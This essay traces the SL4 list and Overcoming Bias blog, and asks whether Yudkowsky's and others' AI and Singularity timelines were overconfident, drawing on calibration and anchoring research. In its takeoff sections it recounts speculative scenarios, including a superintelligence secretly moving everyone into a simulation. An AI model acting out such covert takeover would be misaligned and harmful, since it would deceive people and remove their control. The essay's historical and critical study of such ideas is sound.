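# Charges of bias and overconfidence in the AI predictions of the SL4 and Overcoming Bias community

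## Who were the SL4 and Overcoming Bias writers, and how did they think beliefs should be formed?

SL4 was an email list, started in February 2000, for people who expected technology to produce minds smarter than human ones and wanted to discuss what would follow. Overcoming Bias was a group blog, started in November 2006, about why people believe false things and how they might stop. The two shared several contributors, including their most prolific AI writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They published much of the early argument that artificial intelligence could destroy or rescue humanity, and much of the early argument that such predictions were badly reasoned. Most of this is in public, dated posts, so readers can check what people claimed at the time.

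### From the Extropians to LessWrong

SL4 and Overcoming Bias both grew out of the Extropians list, which began in 1991. Its members were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. A cover story in The Observer (1995) called them "a loose association" of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians, and named the British-born Max More as the prime mover. In September 1998 the list's members argued at length about the Singularity with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the term. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) preserves part of that discussion. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky both appear there, ten years before their better-known debate on Overcoming Bias.

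Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, was nineteen when he announced a mailing list for people who would do something about the Singularity, in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 5 April 1999). The members' common aim was to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. The charter ruled out debate over whether such a future was desirable and sent anyone who wanted that debate back to the Extropians. It also set up a subject tag, RATN, for objecting that an earlier post contained an error of reasoning. Objectors were supposed to name the fallacy if it had a name. The habit of answering an argument by diagnosing its mistake is therefore older than both SL4 and Overcoming Bias.

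SL4 followed within a year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. By 12 March a member had shared a Washington Post report on Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who feared that new technologies might cause something like human extinction. Greg A (2000), who ran a small technology company, replied that the answer was the kind of technology his company was developing. One member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes SL4 as a split from the Extropians list, with all kinds of wild ideas in circulation, the biggest being artificial general intelligence (a machine that can think about the whole range of subjects people can).

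SL4 stands for "shock level four". Yudkowsky had drawn up a scale of future technologies, from level 0, roughly those of the present, through very long lifespans and then human-level AI, up to level 4, the Singularity. A person's level was the highest one they could contemplate calmly. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, complained that people were using the scale for what fascinated them, when he had meant it to measure "what you could take in stride, not what you knew about". As a quick test, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, suggested in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* that you have found your level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones flaky. It added that it was not endorsing any level as correct.

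As its name implied, the SL4 list was for readers who were past being shocked. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, a notice from February 2002, Yudkowsky explained that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and that advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics again. This is a sensible way to keep discussions from starting over every week, but it makes participation harder for newcomers who think the basics are wrong.

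The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence came after the two lists and before the blog. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The following April, Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that it had become a public charity and could take tax-deductible donations. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. So from 2000 onwards, Yudkowsky worked for an organisation that existed to solve the problem he was arguing was important.

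Overcoming Bias had a wider membership. Hanson started it, and its first post seems to date from 20 November 2006. An early list of contributors on Timelines Wiki has 21 names, including the philosopher Michael Huemer, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, who study prediction markets, and old Extropians such as Hal Finney. According to the EA Forum, Hanson and Yudkowsky were the primary authors. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to LessWrong as seed material. LessWrong was a community blog "devoted to refining the art of human rationality", and it opened to posts from non-administrators on 5 March. SL4 became less active as discussion moved elsewhere.

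Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who had previously worked in AI research. He took the prospect of world-changing machines as seriously as Yudkowsky did, but disagreed with him about how they would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges from late 2008 and lists Hanson as an associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005. Bostrom also wrote for Overcoming Bias and gave the group's concerns a place in academia. Ben Goertzel was trying to build general AI at a company called Webmind, and he alternately collaborated with the Singularity Institute and criticized it. Richard Loosemore, a researcher in cognitive science and AI, clashed with Yudkowsky over both subjects on SL4.

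### What they expected to happen

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge reasoned that progress will go much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, because the new minds can create still more intelligent ones in still less time. Many people have since used "Singularity" for any period of very rapid technological change, but this community used it more narrowly. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) defined it as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, and the Singularity Institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, used nearly the same words in 2004. AI was only one route to it, and the newsletter also mentioned brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering and computer emulation of a scanned brain.

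Yudkowsky proposed building a seed AI, a program that would repeatedly improve its own design until it exceeded human intelligence. Programmers would write a first version that was less intelligent than a person but could modify its own code. Each round of changes would make it better at designing AI, so the next round could go further. Nobody would have to know how to write the final, superhuman version. Yudkowsky thought programs had a natural advantage at this work. People see shapes effortlessly because they have a visual cortex, but they have no equivalent for reading code, and he compared the human programmer to a blind painter. His best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at game-playing and circuit design.

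The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. As Yudkowsky summarises it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a sufficiently advanced machine builds a smarter version of itself, which builds a smarter one again, until the result vastly exceeds human intelligence. A hard takeoff, or "foom", is the more specific claim that AI will go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within days to a few years, inside one project. Someone can accept Good's idea and still expect the process to take decades, or to run through the whole economy with thousands of firms each contributing a little. Hanson held a view of this kind.

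In *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) briefly described a fast scenario. Given a planetary computer network, some seed AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory with poor internet security, it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". He added, "Or at least that's the idea." The original *Plan* called for an open-source effort and a whole AI industry, on the grounds that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. After the Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky attached a note calling much of the plan obsolete. He now thought that a private research team might succeed with fewer resources.

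If one program is going to have that much power, its goals matter a great deal. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for people. *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length treatment from 2001, set out to design such goals, and Goertzel endorsed it as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. The focus on goals was a change from the 1999 *Plan*, which had treated nanotechnology as the most likely cause of human extinction and sought safety in speed, by building AI before nanotechnology arrived.

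### Two standards for belief

The first standard was Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem* (2003) taught it to readers with little mathematics, using a medical problem that psychologists had already tried on doctors. Suppose 1 per cent of women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

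The prior is the probability before counting the test: 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false, here 80 divided by 9.6, or about 8.3. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

That gives odds of 8.3 to 99, a probability of 7.8 per cent. Counting the women gives the same result. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. About 950 of the 9,900 healthy women also test positive, so only 80 of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive have cancer. Most doctors guess far higher because they focus on the test and forget how rare the disease is.

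The answer depends heavily on the prior. If the woman belonged to a group in which 20 per cent had cancer, the odds would start at 1 to 4, and the same test result would raise her probability of cancer to about 68 per cent. Screening records can settle which prior is right for breast cancer, but no such records exist for smarter-than-human AI, so both the prior and the likelihood ratios are guesses. Two people can apply the rule correctly and still reach very different conclusions, each convinced that the other started from an unreasonable prior.

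Yudkowsky's second essay on the subject, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), was about how to grade beliefs once the answers are known. Beliefs are well calibrated when stated confidence matches how often one is right, so that 80 per cent of the claims a person holds at 80 per cent come true. Overconfidence, the most common failure of calibration, means stating more certainty than one's success rate supports. The essay favoured a logarithmic score, which grades forecasters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If someone says "90 per cent" on a long run of yes-or-no questions and is right on 70 per cent of them, the average penalty, using base-2 logarithms, is about 1.10 per question. Saying "70 per cent" would have reduced it to 0.88. Saying "50 per cent" every time would have given a penalty of exactly 1.00, so the overconfident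 forecaster does worse than someone who claims to know nothing.

Judging calibration takes many predictions. A single forecast cannot be well or badly calibrated, unless someone gives it a probability of 0 or 100 per cent and is wrong. The arrival of superhuman AI is a single event, so a writer's calibration about it has to be judged from their other predictions, or from how well people in general make predictions of that sort.

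The second standard came from heuristics and biases, a research programme in psychology that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began around 1970. They argued that people judge probabilities with mental shortcuts, such as asking how easily examples come to mind or how closely a case resembles a stereotype. The shortcuts often work, but when they fail they lean in a predictable direction, so the errors do not cancel out across a crowd. Experts make these errors too, and reading about an error does not reliably stop people from making it. For the Overcoming Bias writers, Bayes' rule described how a perfect reasoner would form beliefs, and the experiments showed how real people depart from it.

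The blog took its name and purpose from that programme. In his opening notice in November 2006, Hanson asked how people can better believe what is true, and invited contributors who were serious about correcting their own biases. He warned that minds are prone to overconfidence and wishful thinking, and to assuring themselves that they have already corrected for these when they have not.

### Which came first

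Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, according to Timelines Wiki, and *The Plan to Singularity* in 1999. His essays on Bayes date from 2003 and 2005, so he held his main belief years before he published his standards for judging beliefs. A critic can fairly suspect that he adopted those standards to defend a conclusion he had already reached. But a belief with a poor origin can still pass a good test later, and Yudkowsky did change his mind about something important in between, when he began to put the safe design of an AI's goals ahead of the race to build one.

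Not everyone on the lists was certain. In April 2001 Adrian Tymes, in a message that Arctic Fox (2001) quoted in reply, told Yudkowsky that his handling of some sudden publicity could make the difference between an early Singularity with Friendly AI and a later one without it. Tymes put the chance of this at single-digit percentages at best, but he was still suggesting that one man's handling of the press might decide humanity's future. Much of the writing on these lists combines careful hedging with claims this large, and outsiders tended to notice the claims.

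*Shock Levels Are Point Estimates*, a later post on LessWrong, objected that people in the community had come to regard higher shock levels as more correct. On Bayesian grounds that is a bad sign. New evidence might move an estimate either way, and anyone who expects it to push the estimate up should have raised it already. If members reliably move up the scale as they read more, they are either encountering evidence they should have anticipated or mistaking familiarity with an idea for evidence.

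Yudkowsky seems to have recognised that discussions of rationality and AI interfered with each other. When LessWrong opened in 2009 as a site for refining human rationality, it had a temporary ban on discussing Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute, according to Timelines Wiki.

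## What did they predict about AI, and how sure were they?

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005, for finishing a smarter-than-human AI. He wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it", and that 2010 was "not the most likely date". He chose 2010 because he expected nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) to become deadly around then.

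People on these lists made four kinds of statement about the future, and each takes different evidence to refute. A target is a date by which someone means to finish a job, and missing it may only show that the funding never came. A deadline is the date after which finishing would be too late, so it depends on a forecast about some rival danger. A forecast is a claim about when something will happen, ideally with a probability. The fourth kind is a claim about what an AI would do once built, which has no date and could be true even if AI took another century.

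### The target and the nanotechnology deadline

Yudkowsky worked out his deadline in what he called CRNS time, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if progress kept its current pace and none of the other technologies on his list came first. For nanotechnology he gave a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, a 65 per cent chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. He reached these figures by adjusting expert guesses, including a guess of 2015 from Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the date for even odds to 2010 or earlier.

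He estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, in 2040. He called these numbers best guesses and admitted that he had not explained where they came from.

On those dates, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI, and he projected that, without intervention, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. The *Plan* was an attempt to bring AI forward by ten to fifteen years. His forecast for AI at this point was therefore 2020, and a critic who quotes 2005 or 2010 from the *Plan* as a failed forecast is mistaking a target for a forecast. He did not promise to meet the target. He thought an institute of a couple of dozen people might be too small to do it, and he called the prospect of beating a 2005 deadline "damned tenuous".

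He sounded surer elsewhere. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, an essay that warns readers against relying too heavily on his judgement, quotes a piece he last updated in 1999. In it he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse". The essay openly collects his worst predictions, and it notes that he was only about twenty. Still, the nanotechnology guess does not fit well with the *Plan*, which left half the probability after 2010 even once he had moved its halfway point to that year.

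He gave no figure for the chance that nanotechnology would destroy humanity once it arrived. In the *Plan* he called that chance significant and thought most people on Earth would probably become casualties. He also admitted that he found the descent into chaos difficult to visualise and could not find an account of what nanotechnology would be able to do at each stage. The deadline mattered because of this predicted destruction, which he had thought through in much less detail than the date.

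The *Plan* does contain a formula for choosing between actions, which multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability and adds up the results. He used a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war only as an example. He said he had never done the arithmetic, and that getting the relative quantities right to within an order of magnitude was enough. That is a loose standard, since an order of magnitude separates 5 per cent from 50.

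### How the target turned into a forecast

In January 2001, Jim Fehlinger, a reader of Yudkowsky's web articles, recalled that the predicted date of the Singularity had moved from 2035, when he would be 83, to 2025, and then to 2008, before he would have paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky told him not to count on escaping the mortgage, because the range "still goes up to 2020", but wrote that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

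In a statement from the same year, also quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the Singularity Institute forecast that its AI would reach "transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Within a year or two, the expected date had moved from 2020 to roughly when Yudkowsky had said humanity needed AI to arrive. This is reason to worry that he was fitting his expectations to his needs, though it does not prove it.

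He gave Fehlinger four reasons for the shift. The main one was that he had stopped imagining a seed AI as the joint work of the whole human race and had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. He reasoned that brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, so a brain has to use enormous numbers of them in parallel to do things that a fast processor could do one after another. A spreadsheet would also need massively parallel hardware if it had to run at 200 steps a second.

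The third reason was that nanotechnology, cognitive science and commercial AI had all moved faster than he had expected. The last was a change in the question he was asking, which may be sensible for planning a life but is not evidence about AI. He used to joke about whether he would ever collect any Social Security, and now he asked when he would have to do something to get it done before the Singularity.

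The point about computing power is worth putting into numbers, because forecasts of this period so often depended on hardware. If AI arrives when computers are powerful enough, the wait is:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power available)

If computing power doubles every eighteen months, each tenfold cut in the power needed brings the date forward by about five years. Cutting the estimate by three or four orders of magnitude therefore brings it forward by 15 to 20 years, and Yudkowsky's date moved 17 years, from 2025 to 2008. He did not present this calculation, and he put his own design first among his reasons. But it shows how far one person's new idea about neurons could move a predicted date.

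The design mattered even more, and Yudkowsky's evidence for it was his confidence in himself. In 1999 a list member refused to write cheques for his project because he thought it rested on a fallacy. Yudkowsky answered that he could understand that. He would say, if not for "my belief that *I* can do it", that Lenat and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had another twenty years of work ahead of them at their best, and that almost everyone else was hopeless. Twenty years from 1999 is very close to the *Plan*'s date of 2020, so Yudkowsky's belief in his own ability seems to explain much of the gap between 2020 and 2008.

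A profile of Yudkowsky in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, quotes Goertzel as saying that the young Yudkowsky seemed to think that general AI was coming soon and that he was the only person on the planet smart enough to create it. Goertzel was speaking long afterwards and has often disagreed with Yudkowsky, but his recollection agrees with what Yudkowsky wrote at the time.

### Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil

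Yudkowsky's dates were early but not unusual among the people around him. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an online copy of the essay that gave the community its central idea, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came "before 2005 or after 2030". He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years. Vinge also quoted I. J. Good's view from the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, a forecast that had failed by the time SL4 was a year old.

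Vinge based his window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain, which gives 2002 to 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people generally believed, and that the gap might be as large as ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes 15 years and closing the larger one takes 50, so the two minorities were about 35 years apart on hardware alone.

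Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. He also said he would be surprised if they arrived after 2030. But if hardware parity could come as late as 2032, and the software later still, an arrival after 2030 should not have surprised him. He was more careful about whether the Singularity would happen at all. If it did not, he wrote, readers should expect to see hardware improvement level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. He also began his claim that nobody could prevent the Singularity with the words "if the technological Singularity can happen".

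Bostrom's 1998 paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated that matching the brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and extended the hardware trend until it passed those figures. On that trend, hardware would reach the higher figure 15 years after the lower one. For the software, he looked to neuroscience to supply enough of the brain's methods of learning.

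Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, gave the latest dates of the three. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and set the Singularity, by which he meant a profound transformation of human life, at 2045. His 2029 date is therefore the one to compare with Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030.

Kurzweil argued from the history of technology as a whole. In a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he wrote that people assume change will continue at the rate they have recently experienced, when the rate itself grows exponentially. The twenty-first century would therefore bring "more like 20,000 years of progress". An exponential trend implies more progress than a linear one, but Kurzweil, like the others, still needed an estimate of the brain to work out how much progress a mind requires.

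These forecasters read one another's work and relied on much the same hardware trend, so their four forecasts were not independent. If the trend was a poor guide to AI, all four would be wrong.

### What an AI would do once it existed

In May 2001 Yudkowsky described the "fast path" as the claim that an AI above a certain threshold "flashes off to superintelligence in relatively short order". On the slow path, AI would reach human level and stay near it for decades. He added that a significant faction regarded the slow path as "well, silly".

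Yudkowsky was answering Samantha Atkins, who had objected that the fast path took "a lot of 'friggin magic'". She wrote that it assumed people could build a true AI and a superintelligence, and also make it wise and Friendly. Yudkowsky replied that it assumed none of this, because the claim applied only after somebody had built the AI. He was right about the logic, but Atkins was asking whether the whole scenario would come true, which depended on the earlier steps too.

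Yudkowsky had made his argument for the last step by 1998. He reasoned that the process keeps going only if each gain in intelligence produces enough further gain. If every improvement makes possible another one half as large, the total comes to only twice the first step (1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2), and the AI stalls. If every improvement makes possible one that is 1.1 times as large, the total grows without limit. Only a narrow band of ratios near 1 gives slow, steady progress, so he expected either a stall or a "snap".

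The weak point is time, because a process can sustain itself and still be slow. If each round took a year and produced an improvement 1.1 times as large as the last, the improvements would take about seven years to double in size. The ratio could also fall as the easy improvements ran out. He said he was guessing where the first bottleneck would be, and wrote, "Certain? No, of course not." In February 2002 Yudkowsky warned SL4 against assuming that self-improvement would be at least exponential in its early stages, or at most exponential in its later ones.

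Other members asked Yudkowsky and others for reasons to expect a sudden takeoff. In May 2001 Anders Sandberg told Eugene Leitl that he was making a hidden assumption that software would improve in a jump, and asked if there was any reason to believe it. Leitl replied that of course he was, since spelling out every assumption would take all day and bore most readers. Some months later, in *how shall the singularity take off?*, Jones (2001) was still bothered by Yudkowsky's remark about people "in denial of the hard-takeoff model". He asked the list to consider alternatives and write down equations for them. He suggested that growth might depend on terms that nobody knew about because they had always been zero at historical rates.

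Goertzel accepted that a Singularity was coming but disagreed with Yudkowsky about the order of events. On SL4 in April 2001, he proposed starting with a formal database of knowledge about algorithms and an efficient programming language with precise rules of meaning. He thought Yudkowsky wanted to use self-modification earlier, to reach the first fairly intelligent AI. After much thought, Goertzel had not found a good way to do that, though he was not completely sure the approach was wrong.

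Readers could also mistake a claim about what an AI could do for a forecast of what it would do. In April 2002 a member posting as spike66 summarised the hardest takeoff he knew of, in which, in the last few minutes, the AI writes all its own software and then moves every sentient being into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. Yudkowsky replied that any superintelligence worthy of the name *could* do that, which is much weaker than saying that one will.

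By December 2004, Yudkowsky was describing his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences as a mistake. No superintelligence had been built, so he must have changed his mind because of arguments. That is to his credit, but it also shows that he could be very confident about this subject and wrong.

The main predictions, with the kind of statement each one was:

| Year | Who | Prediction | Kind of statement | Stated confidence |
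|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Forecast | "Surprised" if outside the range |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Forecast | A case for believing it |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology "no later than 2010" | Forecast of a rival danger | "My own guess" |
| 1999–2000 | Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020 | Forecast behind the deadline | 95 per cent |
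| 1999–2000 | Yudkowsky | Seed AI finished by 2010, or better by 2005 | Target | "Not the most likely date" |
| 1999–2000 | Yudkowsky | AI in 2020 at the current rate | Conditional forecast | Best guess |
| 2001 | Singularity Institute | Transhuman AI between 2005 and 2020 | Forecast | "Probably" 2008 or 2010 |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | Superintelligence soon after a threshold AI | Claim about what follows AI | No figure |
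| 2005 | Kurzweil | Human-level AI by 2029, Singularity in 2045 | Forecast | Specific years |

### A 5 per cent chance for Eurisko

Yudkowsky did once put a number on the chance of a takeoff. It concerned Eurisko, a program Lenat wrote in the early 1980s to discover new rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. Lenat never released the source code, according to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, which left outsiders free to speculate about the program. In a Hacker News thread started by wodow, a commenter called thom remembers people on SL4 speaking reverently of Eurisko. He also remembers Yudkowsky arguing that Lenat should have seen some chance of a hard takeoff when he first ran it.

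In a discussion on SL4 in April 2001, Yudkowsky put the chance at 5 per cent. He meant this as the right estimate for someone who knew only what people knew when Lenat first switched the program on. Yudkowsky was a small child then, so he was judging later what a careful person should have thought. A retelling that leaves out the timing makes it sound as if he watched the program start up and expected the end of the world.

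Eurisko did not take off, but this hardly counts against the 5 per cent estimate, which implied a 95 per cent chance of that outcome. On the logarithmic score that Yudkowsky later favoured, the estimate receives a penalty of 0.07, compared with zero for ruling a takeoff out. If each such program had an independent 5 per cent chance of taking off, it would take about sixty programs for the probability of no takeoff to fall to 1 in 20.

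How far short Eurisko fell is better evidence. It ran on very little computing power, and the rules it could change were quite limited. A defender can reply that this is hindsight. Someone who knows that enough uranium will explode, but not how much is enough, may reasonably be nervous about two lumps that turn out to be far too small. That reply is fair only if people at the time could not have worked out Eurisko's limits, and Lenat knew what hardware he was using.

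In September 1998 a member of the Extropians list told Yudkowsky that he was citing Eurisko as a big win while ignoring the conclusion of its author, Lenat, that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting many small ones. Lenat acted on this conclusion by building Cyc, a huge hand-made store of everyday knowledge. Cyc had far more computing power behind it than Eurisko, and it did not take off either.

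## Were their probabilities and date ranges too confident?

Yudkowsky once gave a 90 per cent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. In 2008 he wrote that this now seemed to him "like complete gibberish", and he wondered where he had got the numbers. The most prominent of those accused of overconfidence has therefore already admitted it. His admission could be mistaken, so the evidence is still worth examining.

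The confession comes near the end of Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited. The chapter introduces the psychology of judgement to people who assess dangers to all of humanity. In May 2006, Yudkowsky told SL4 that he had known nothing about heuristics and biases until 2003, and had then thrown out all his earlier futurism and started again. He also wrote that building an AI would be easier than getting people to stop predicting when one would arrive.

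A month later he sent drafts of the chapter and a companion chapter on AI to SL4 and several other lists. In the accompanying message, *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he asked readers to report gross mistakes while he could still fix them. He advised anyone planning to read both chapters to start with the one on biases.

### How often people miss their own ranges

Suppose someone asks you how many eggs American farms produce in a year. You name a figure so low that you are 99 per cent sure the true number is above it, and another so high that you are 99 per cent sure the true number is below it. These figures are the ends of your 98 per cent range. If you are well calibrated and do this for a hundred different quantities, the true number should fall outside your range about twice.

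Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran this experiment, and Yudkowsky leans heavily on their results. Their subjects answered 1,000 such questions between them, and the truth fell outside the range 426 times. Other groups got more demanding instructions:

| What the subjects had to give | Misses if well calibrated | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| A 98 per cent range | 2% | 42.6% |
| Bounds they were 99.9 per cent sure of on each side | 0.2% | 40% |
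| A "minimum" and a "maximum" | Close to 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | Close to 0% | 38% |
| A 98 per cent range, after training | 2% | 19% |

People asked to name an astonishing value missed almost as often as people asked to name a merely unlikely one, which suggests that they all set their limits at about the same place whatever percentage they were given. Training helped. After Alpert and Raiffa scored a new group, told them the results and explained calibration at length, the group's misses fell from 34 per cent to 19, which was still more than nine times too many.

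In a second kind of experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that their answer was right. The subjects were reasonably well calibrated up to odds of 3 to 1, but beyond that their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, 73 per cent of their answers were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, 90 per cent were right, so odds of 9 to 1 would have been accurate.

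Experts did no better in the cases Yudkowsky cites. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed, each giving a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained the actual height. If the engineers had been independent and well calibrated, that would happen once in 128 tries, but they were judging the same embankment and probably shared some wrong assumptions. In another study, doctors examined 1,531 patients with coughs. They gave the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia an average probability of 88 per cent, but fewer than 20 per cent of those patients had it.

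These results are old, and psychology has since discarded many findings of similar age. The evidence for overconfidence was already broad when Yudkowsky wrote. In 1982, Lichtenstein and colleagues had reviewed 34 experiments and found it nearly everywhere. The main challenge since then has come from Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who argued in 1991 that experimenters tend to pick questions with surprising answers. When Gigerenzer's group drew two-choice questions at random from a natural set, most of the overconfidence disappeared. But AI forecasters give ranges, and the tendency to make ranges too narrow has been much harder to eliminate.

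### Why a best guess can make a range too narrow

Yudkowsky explains narrow ranges using research on anchoring, the pull that a starting number has on a later estimate. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 45 per cent among people who saw 65 and 25 per cent among those who saw 10. (Yudkowsky gives the low number as 15, but it is 10 in the original paper.) The subjects had every reason to think that the number on the wheel was irrelevant, and paying them for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

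Absurd anchors work too. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people when Einstein first visited the United States, after making them consider either 1215 or 1992. The effect was as large as with the sensible anchors 1905 and 1939. Subjects in such experiments usually deny that the number influenced them. Anchoring has also held up better in recent replications than most effects in social psychology. It was among the strongest effects in the Many Labs project, which repeated a set of classic experiments across dozens of groups of subjects and published its results in 2014.

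Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, move away until they reach an answer that sounds plausible, and stop too soon. Yudkowsky applies this to an imaginary expert on "Substance P", an explosive that could wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal hit it. The expert's best guess is that detonation takes 4,000 terawatts. Asked for a 98 per cent range, he says 500 to 80,000, and he calls 10 terawatts impossible. The range looks wide, with a top 160 times the bottom, but he built it by starting at 4,000 and moving outwards only until the numbers sounded improbable. He should have kept going until there was just a 1 per cent chance that the true value lay beyond each end.

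This explanation is less certain than the finding it explains. The wheel gave people an uninformative number, while forecasters start from their own best guess, which they have reasons for. When Richard Block and David Harper tested the idea in 1991, people who first wrote down their own best guess gave somewhat better calibrated ranges than people who did not, so starting from a best guess may not by itself worsen calibration. A safer conclusion is that people stop widening their ranges when the remaining values feel unlikely, which is much too early.

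### How 2008 to 2015 became 2005 to 2020

One writer from this circle recalls using the same procedure. He says that a few years earlier he would have put the Singularity between 2005 and 2020. His real guess had been around 2008 to 2015, and he had widened that range at both ends until a Singularity outside it did not seem very likely.

The recollection needs some tracing because it now appears without its author or date. A reader found the passage on Google and pasted it into a LessWrong discussion of the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that people tend to predict the Singularity for just before they expect to die. Readers were arguing over whether Yudkowsky had ever predicted a Singularity in 2005.

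Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote the recollection. On 22 January 2002 a member of the Extropians list asked him whether his dates had changed. He answered that his range was currently 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015". Both pairs of dates match the recollection exactly, so he must have written it some years after 2002. The same exchange shows how quickly such forecasts get garbled. The questioner thought Yudkowsky had once predicted a hard takeoff in 2006, which Yudkowsky could not remember doing. The questioner also thought he had given a range running to 2025 in January 2001, when he had in fact dismissed 2025 as absurdly late.

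The 2002 message confirms the two ranges but not how he got from one to the other. The only evidence for that is his memory, and there is a small reason to doubt it. The Singularity Institute's 2001 statement already had 2005 and 2020 as its outer dates, but its most likely dates were 2008 or 2010. If he had made the wide range by stretching the narrow one, both should have changed together. He may have remembered the process as tidier than it was.

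If he remembered correctly, he set his range as the expert on Substance P did, adding three years at the front and five at the back and stopping when the dates outside seemed unlikely. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" had a calculation pointing to 2021. His later estimates had included 2025 and 2008. Since his best guess had recently moved by seventeen years, he had good evidence that it could be wrong by more than five.

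He could also have asked what would have to be true for AI to take until 2040 or 2060. The answer was easy to find, because in 1999 he had estimated that even his best rivals would need another twenty years. If his own design was wrong and his rivals did less than their best, the Singularity would come after 2020. His range therefore left out almost every case in which he didn't build the AI himself.

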